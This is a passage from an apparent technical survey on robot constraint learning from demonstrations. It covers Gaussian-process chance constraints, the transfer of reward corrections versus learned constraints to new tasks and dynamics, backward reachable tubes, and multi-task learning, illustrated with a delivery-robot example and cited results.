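The maze result is therefore mainly evidence for looking before committing, and weaker evidence about how much risk to accept when looking is impossible. Each of the two experiments also compares planners in only one simulated scene, with the true constraints drawn from the posterior.

### Later tests

A later paper from the same group, *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021), tests the posterior more fairly by using true constraints that were not drawn from it. The paper models the unknown constraint with a Gaussian process, a distribution over smooth functions that becomes more uncertain far from the data. The planner accepts a trajectory only if the probability that all its points are safe is at least 0.9, taking into account the correlations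 between them.

All eleven plans, five for a simulated car on hilly ground and six for a drone flying around a tree, satisfied the true constraint. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if the plans were independent, eleven successes would be compatible with a true safety probability as low as about 0.76. The comparisons with other methods measured how accurately each method learned the constraint, so they do not repeat the earlier comparison between planners.

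A Gaussian process also removes the guarantee that the demonstrated behaviour is allowed. It gives every state some probability of being unsafe, including the states the demonstrator visited, so requiring certainty would make every problem infeasible. Chou and colleagues instead penalise the model in training if a demonstrated state isn't safe by a chosen number of standard deviations. They also tested how many states a cautious map would misclassify, if it counted a state as safe only when its estimate was at least 2.33 standard deviations on the safe side:

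| Task | Wrongly called safe, best estimate | Wrongly called safe, cautious map | Wrongly called unsafe, best estimate | Wrongly called unsafe, cautious map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car on hills | 1.7% | 0.04% | 0.4% | 66% |
| drone and two boxes | 3.2% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 87% |
| drone and tree | 0.6% | 0% | 0.7% | 38% |
| robot arm | 1.4% | 0.003% | 0.7% | 73% |

The cautious map almost never marks an unsafe state as safe, but on the two-box task it wrongly rules out 87% of states. Chou and colleagues say this can be desirable because it keeps plans near the demonstrations and away from obstacles that the demonstrations did not reveal. That works if the new start and goal are also near the demonstrations. The planner uses the probability for the whole trajectory instead of this map, so the table shows how quickly certainty runs out, not how often planning failed.

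Recent work has moved towards learning a single constraint without unsafe data. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) trains a neural network on safe demonstrations and on imagined trajectories that would have earned more reward. It reports better constraint recovery and safer behaviour than earlier methods that learn from fixed datasets. Planning with one constraint avoids conflicts between hypotheses, but it leaves out the other constraints that would have fitted the data. The results therefore don't show how to plan when those constraints conflict.

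### A warning or an artefact?

An infeasible problem can be a useful warning that the robot doesn't know enough to be sure of obeying the rule, and it is most useful when the robot can ask someone. Suppose the delivery robot may ask one question, and asks whether the short route is forbidden. If the answer is no, it takes that route and earns 10. If the answer is yes, the other routes must be allowed, so it takes the medium one and earns 8. It never breaks the rule, and its average return is 9.8, as high as it would be with full knowledge. Asking about the long route would also make the problem feasible, but with an average return of only 4.06.

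On the other hand, a problem can be infeasible only because of very unlikely hypotheses. The three-route problem is infeasible whether the long route has a 1% or a 0.0001% chance of being forbidden, and a sampling planner's chance of discovering the infeasibility depends on how many samples it draws. If the planner reports only that the problem is infeasible, an engineer can't tell whether the cause is a negligible doubt or a serious one.

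The smallest achievable probability of violation separates the two cases much better. It is 0.01 for the delivery robot, but the best value the planner found for the drone with the payload was 0.31. The robot might reasonably go ahead if violations are minor, whereas the drone probably needs more time, a lighter load or another demonstration. In a smaller test by Chou and colleagues, a planner found a path that broke only one of 100 sampled constraints. The path satisfied the true constraint, but a planner that required all 100 to hold would have rejected it.

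This measure has weaknesses too. With 20 samples, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the delivery robot's routes is not prohibited in any of them, in which case the estimated minimum probability of violation would be zero, although the true value is 0.01. Unlike the yes-or-no answer, the estimate improves with more samples, but it still depends on the posterior. Where the demonstrations contain no evidence, a small probability of violation may only reflect the prior.

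Another remedy is to delete doubtful constraints before planning. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) starts with many candidate limits on distances and orientations, keeps only those that some demonstration reached, and then applies a sensitivity check. This makes planning simpler and conflicts less likely. But a limit can also appear inactive because the demonstrators had no reason to go near it. Under this rule, the delivery robot would probably drop the ban on the long route, because hardly anyone would take that route anyway. The worst-case plan would then be to take the long route on every trip, even though the ban on it was the one prohibition the demonstrations had never tested.

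## Using the posterior in a new task or environment

A posterior is most useful when the robot can plan with it in situations the demonstrators never faced. Starts and goals may change, the reward may change when the robot gets a new task, and the dynamics may change when a robot with different brakes takes over the route. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) points out that a policy copied from the demonstrator can behave senselessly in a new environment and may break constraints that exist only there. The robot therefore has to transfer what it learned about the reward or the constraint, rather than the policy.

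### Folding the constraint into the reward

Constraint learning is usually a search on three levels. The learner looks for a cost $c$ and a multiplier $\lambda$ that make the expert's policy $\pi_E$ look as good as possible next to the best alternative:

$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda>0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\big[\rho(\pi_E,\,r-\lambda c)-\rho(\pi,\,r-\lambda c)\big].$$

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) argue in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the middle level is unnecessary. If every positive multiple of a candidate cost is also a candidate, a search over $c$ already covers every $\lambda c$. The learner can then fix $\lambda=1$ and use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to find a single correction to the known reward, $\Delta=-c$.

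Hugessen and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of part of their track. The baseline was a standard method that searches on all three levels. They measured how often an episode contained a violation and how much reward the robot collected before the first violation, and summarised each measure with four statistics over five training runs.

| Method | Reward before first violation, compared with baseline | Violation rate, compared with baseline |
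|---|---|---|
| reward correction | mostly higher, not always significantly | significantly lower on three of four statistics |
| reward correction with three stabilising changes | significantly higher on all four | significantly lower on three of four |

The most useful of the three changes penalised the learner for assigning any cost to the expert's own behaviour. The improved method also performed well when 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contained violations, although its advantage in reward was significant only at 20%.

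These results are good evidence for the simpler search, but Hugessen and colleagues say they can't conclude that it is always better. The methods they compared used different algorithms to train their policies, and results varied a lot between runs. The benchmark also tested each method in the environment it had learned from, so it doesn't measure transfer.

### When a new task cancels the correction

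*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang et al., 2025) compares the two approaches formally. In the paper, a correction $\Delta$ to the original reward $r$ is feasible if the expert's policy is optimal for $r+\Delta$, and a cost $c$ is feasible if that policy is optimal for $r$ among policies that satisfy the constraint.

Both definitions lead to conditions on single actions. Let $Q_f(s,a)$ be the expected discounted total of $f$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the expert, and let $V_f(s)$ be the total from following the expert throughout.

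| Action $a$ in state $s$ | Feasible correction | Feasible cost |
|---|---|---|
| the expert takes it | $Q_{r+\Delta}=V_{r+\Delta}$ | $Q_c=V_c$ |
| the expert avoids it, though it would earn more | $Q_{r+\Delta}\le V_{r+\Delta}$ | $Q_c>V_c$ |
| the expert avoids it, and it wouldn't earn more | $Q_{r+\Delta}\le V_{r+\Delta}$ | $Q_c\le V_c$ |

The conditions on costs apply if the constraint is hard, or if it is budgeted and the expert's policy is deterministic.

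The approaches differ most on actions that the expert avoids even though they would earn more reward. A correction only has to make such an action no better than the expert's choice, so it can be as small as the action's advantage in the demonstrations. A feasible cost has to be positive somewhere after the action, and a hard constraint forbids any positive cost, however high the reward.

Suppose the delivery robot watches experts take the medium route and infers that the short one is forbidden. It records this as a correction of −20 to the short route's reward, which makes the returns −10, 8 and 4. A new customer then pays 25 more for deliveries by the short route. The returns become 15, 8 and 4, so the robot takes the forbidden route. A robot that had recorded a prohibition would still take the medium route and earn 8. The correction of −20 stops keeping the robot off the short route once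 the bonus exceeds 18. A correction of −3 would explain the demonstrations equally well but stop working once the bonus exceeded 1.

If the −20 stood for a toll, the first robot was right to pay it and collect the bonus, and a robot that treated the toll as a ban would lose 7. The transfer goes wrong only if the correction stands for a rule that people wouldn't trade for money.

Yue and colleagues generalise the example to sequences of actions. Let $Q$ be the corrected action values in the old environment and $Q'$ those in the new one. Write $P_\pi$ for the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next when the agent follows $\pi$, with a prime for the new environment. Then

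$$Q'-Q=(I-\gamma P'_{\pi'})^{-1}\big[\,r'-r+\gamma\,(P'_{\pi'}-P_\pi)\,Q\,\big].$$

The agent takes a forbidden action in the new environment if this change raises that action's value, relative to every other action's, by more than the previous gap between them. For the delivery robot, $Q=(-10,8,4)$ and the change is $(25,0,0)$. The short route was 18 below the medium route, the best of the three, so an increase of 25 is enough to make the robot choose it. A change in dynamics can have the same effect without any new reward, for example by making the permitted route slower.

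The paper's numerical example is a grid of ten cells, with a reward of 10 at the goal and one forbidden cell on the direct path. At $\gamma=0.7$, a correction of −3 on that cell makes the direct path worth 1.9 and the detour 2.401. In the new environment, the reward is 20 and some moves on the detour are unreliable. The direct path is now worth 6.8 and the detour 4.046, so the agent goes through the forbidden cell. The larger reward alone would have caused this. With reliable moves and a reward of $R$, the direct path is worth $0.49R-3$ and the detour $0.2401R$, so the correction fails once $R$ exceeds about 12.

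### What a transferred prohibition covers

For hard constraints, Yue and colleagues prove that a feasible cost learned in the old environment keeps the agent from taking certain forbidden actions in the new one. The guarantee covers the state-action pairs that would earn more than the expert's behaviour in both environments. An expert who avoids these pairs must be obeying a constraint, so they are forbidden in both.

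Actions that become tempting only in the new task are outside the overlap. In the delivery example, the conditions set the cost of the long route to zero, because it earned less than the medium one and there was no reason to take it. If the customer's bonus of 25 applied to the long route instead, its return would rise to 29 and the robot would take it, even if that route was forbidden.

The proof of the lemma also has a gap. It assumes the learned cost is positive on the tempting action itself, but the feasibility condition only requires that the action eventually lead to some cost. Suppose that going down from a path takes a robot across an icy slope and onto a forbidden lawn. A learner that puts the cost only on the slope can explain why experts never go down. If someone then builds steps that bypass the slope, going down still leads to the lawn, but the learned cost no longer rules it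 out. The lemma holds if the cost is on the action, or if it is on the lawn and the robot's plan accounts for where the action leads.

A safe plan can still be a poor one, since a cost that forbids everything the experts didn't do is safe too. Yue and colleagues therefore bound the loss from planning with a learned cost under new dynamics, when the true constraint stays the same:

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\frac{1}{2\eta}\Big(d\,\sin\theta+\sqrt{2\varepsilon_1/\sigma_R}\Big)^2 .$$

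Here $d$ measures the error in the learned cost, and the angle $\theta$ measures how much the dynamics differ, with zero meaning they are the same. $\varepsilon_1$ is an upper bound on the loss that the learned cost would cause in the new task under the old dynamics, and $\eta$ and $\sigma_R$ are constants. The bound requires every policy to visit every permitted state with some minimum frequency. This holds if the agent may start anywhere, but not if it always leaves from the same depot and can avoid whole districts.

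### The price of learning a constraint

Yue and colleagues also compare how much data the approaches need. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed for accuracy $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$\frac{4\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for a correction,}\qquad \frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for a constraint,}$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The second bound is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 400 at $\gamma=0.95$. The constants differ too, because $\sigma$ grows as the smallest nonzero difference in reward between an action and the expert's behaviour shrinks. If rewards and costs are at most 1 and that smallest difference is 0.1, the whole ratio at $\gamma=0.95$ is about 420,000.

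Both expressions are upper bounds, so they don't prove that learning a constraint needs more data. They also assume that the learner can ask what the expert would do in any state, which ordinary demonstrations don't allow. But a plausible reason for the difference is that the constraint learner has to work out whether an avoided action would have earned more reward before it can decide whether that action must be forbidden.

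The experiments fit the theory. In four seven-by-seven grids, the reward at the goal rose from 1 in the old environment to 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the new ones, and the chance of a random move rose from 5% to 10%. The correction was faster to learn than the constraint in the old environments but led to violations in the new ones. With the learned constraint, violations fell to zero and the reward approached the expert's. In a test with the simulated half-cheetah, Yue and colleagues increased rewards by only 10% and added noise to the robot's observations. The correction again failed to prevent violations, and the constraint transferred better.

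One grid also had a budgeted version, in which only the reward changed:

| Reward at the goal in the new task | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correction | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| constraint | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

A budgeted constraint can still fail when the dynamics change. In another of the paper's examples, entering a cell has a true cost of 1 and the limit is 0.8, ignoring a discount that applies to both. A learned cost of 0.85 rules out the direct path, as the true cost does. If the dynamics change so that the move into the cell succeeds only 90% of the time, the expected cost is 0.9 under the true cost but 0.765 under the learned one, so the learned cost now permits a path that violates the constraint.

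All these tests favor the constraint learner, because the true rule was a constraint and the new tasks mostly raised the reward. Yue and colleagues also reused each correction at its learned size. Hugessen and colleagues instead propose learning the correction as a reward but transferring it as a constraint, with a new multiplier for the new task. They argue that this loses nothing in transfer.

This works only if the correction can be read as a constraint. Adding 3 to the medium route explains the experts' choice just as well as subtracting 3 from the short one, but it gives the robot no prohibition to transfer. Hugessen and colleagues recommend restricting the learned term to positive costs, which rules out such bonuses. For a hard constraint, the robot also needs a threshold, because a neural network will assign small costs to permitted states and a limit of zero would ban them.

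With a budget, a new task may require a new multiplier. Lindner and colleagues prove that two tasks with the same constraint may have no shared penalty that makes both experts' policies optimal. For example, the delivery robot may take the short route on 5% of trips in both tasks, but the penalty that makes this plan optimal is exactly 2 in the original task and exactly 27 after the bonus of 25 is added.

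Two robotics papers show that learned constraints can carry over to a new task. In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024), a robot learned to avoid four cups and still avoided them with new starts and goals. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) splits a learned reward into a task part and a constraint part. Its robot learned to keep its distance from one wall and also kept its distance from a wall of a different shape.

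### Points of no return

A change of dynamics raises a further problem, because the learned constraint may describe the demonstrator's abilities as well as the rule. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the failure set, which contains the states that break the rule, from the backward reachable tube, which contains those states and every state from which no action can prevent failure under the worst possible disturbance.

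Suppose a path ends at a forbidden lawn. A heavy robot travelling at 2 metres per second needs 4 metres to stop, and a light one needs 1 metre. The lawn is the failure set for both robots. The heavy robot's tube also includes every state in which it is moving at that speed within 4 metres of the lawn.

An expert who never fails never enters the tube, since failure would follow. Forbidding the tube therefore leaves exactly the same best policies as forbidding the failure set, and safe demonstrations can't distinguish the two rules. Qadri and colleagues then prove that an idealised learner recovers the tube. It trains an unconstrained policy that is random enough to visit every state, then finds the cost that best separates that policy's states from the expert's:

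$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\text{how often the unconstrained policy visits } s}{\text{how often the expert visits } s}.$$

The cost is infinite in every state the expert never visits. The proof assumes that the expert's policy is also random enough to visit every state outside the tube, so the states with infinite cost are exactly those in the tube. Without that assumption, the learner would also forbid any state outside the tube that the expert happened not to visit.

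To test the result with a practical learner, Qadri and colleagues simulated two cars driving around a circular obstacle. One car had about twice as much control over its speed and steering as the other. They trained on about 200 start-goal pairs for each car and computed the true tubes separately. The learned constraints resembled the tubes, and the less agile car had the larger constraint. The agile car's learned constraint was close to the obstacle itself, which may be why earlier work on agile systems seemed to recover the true constraint.

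Their conclusions about transfer come from analysis, not from training one car with the other's constraint. A constraint learned from an agile robot also works for a less agile one. The heavy robot can plan with the light robot's 1-metre tube, and its own dynamics will make it brake 4 metres away. The heavy robot's constraint is too strict for the light robot, which would brake 3 metres earlier than necessary and may even have no valid plan. For example, if a ramp releases the light robot 3 metres from the lawn at 2 metres per second, the robot can easily stop in time but has already violated the transferred constraint.

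Qadri and colleagues also claim that a constraint from a moderately agile system makes a less agile one too cautious. This doesn't follow from their assumptions. They assume that the less agile system's tube contains the more agile system's tube, so any plan that keeps the less agile system safe already stays out of both tubes.

As long as the learned set includes the whole failure set, a transferred tube can reduce the robot's reward or leave it without a plan, but it can't permit a violation, whereas a transferred reward correction can. A learner that marks only part of the tube loses this advantage, as happened with the cost on the icy slope.

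One remedy, which Qadri and colleagues suggest as future work, is to collect demonstrations from systems with different dynamics, learn a tube from each, and forbid only the states that all the tubes share. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, instead use a known model of the dynamics during learning. Their method generates trajectories that the demonstrator could have followed and that score better on the task objective, treats them as unsafe, and solves an integer program to find which states could make them so. It learns a guaranteed subset of the unsafe states, and they report that it generalises across dynamics.

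Rewards don't automatically transfer to new dynamics either. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose which dynamics to request demonstrations under and prove a guarantee that covers any new dynamics, in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *ConTraIRL* (2026) deals with new combinations of dynamics and goals that appear only separately in the demonstrations. Both methods need demonstrations under several dynamics, as does the proposal to intersect tubes.

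### Several tasks, one constraint

Another weakness is that demonstrations of a single task leave most states unvisited, which demonstrations of several tasks help address. The method of Kim and colleagues alternates between training one policy per task to maximize reward under the current constraint and searching for the constraint that best separates all these policies from all the experts. The rewards are known, and the dynamics and the constraint are the same in every task.

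Recovering the constraint exactly this way requires as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, each held back by the constraint. For Yue and colleagues' grids, with 49 cells and eight actions, that would mean 392 experts. Kim and colleagues also prove a weaker result that needs fewer experts. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the observed ones, the learned constraint leads to policies that are nearly as safe and as rewarding as the experts', on average over tasks. The robot may still break the constraint often in a rare task.

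They tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze with ten goals, all in the right-hand column. The robot could walk through walls, but each step inside one counted as a violation. Kim and colleagues print the true and learned maps as ten-by-ten grids, and counting cells gives the following errors:

| How they built the map | Open cells marked as wall (of 64) | Goals marked as wall (of 10) |
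|---|---|---|
| from one task | 15 | 7 |
| average of ten single-task maps | 16 | 6 |
| maximum of ten single-task maps | 33 | 10 |
| from all ten tasks together | 0 | 0 |

None of the maps misses a wall, so their only errors are forbidding cells that are open. Taking the maximum forbids a cell if any of the ten maps does, which makes every goal unreachable. Learning from all the tasks together works because each expert's path shows that some cells are open, and the shared map has to keep the cells on all these paths open.

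### From one estimate to a posterior

The transfer results above are for single learned functions, or for sets of feasible functions without probabilities. Extending them to planning with a posterior is therefore an inference, though parts of it are easy to check with the three-route example.

Suppose the planner uses the original posterior and the short route gains the bonus of 25. In the reward version, the short route now returns 35, or 15 if it is bad. Even the worst-case planner takes it on every trip, because no other plan guarantees more than 15. Greater caution can't help when the penalty is too small under every hypothesis. In the constraint version, the bonus doesn't affect which plans are allowed. At $\varepsilon=0.04$, for example, the best return is still 8.

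A posterior over hard constraints should therefore transfer well to new rewards, in the sense that the same plans stay allowed with the same probabilities of violation. But those probabilities may be least reliable for the plans that the new reward favors. If the bonus applies to the long route, the new reward will favor a route that no demonstrator had a reason to try, and its 0.01 probability of being forbidden comes almost entirely from the prior. This is the probabilistic version of the overlap condition.

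The maze suggests that the learner should condition every hypothesis in the posterior on all the tasks. A zero-one likelihood then ensures that no hypothesis makes a demonstrated goal unreachable. Taking the maximum of ten maps, by contrast, is worst-case planning over ten hypotheses that are each based on only a tenth of the evidence.

New dynamics need different treatment, because the posterior may contain both the failure set and the tube. Suppose the robot has seen only heavy robots near the lawn. The hypotheses "stay off the lawn" and "don't travel at 2 metres per second within 4 metres of it" predict the same behaviour from heavy robots, so more of these demonstrations won't change the odds between them. The choice doesn't matter for a heavy robot. A light robot that plans for the worst case has to obey the stricter rule, and may have no feasible plan. One demonstration in which a light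 robot safely brakes 2 metres from the lawn would eliminate the stricter rule.
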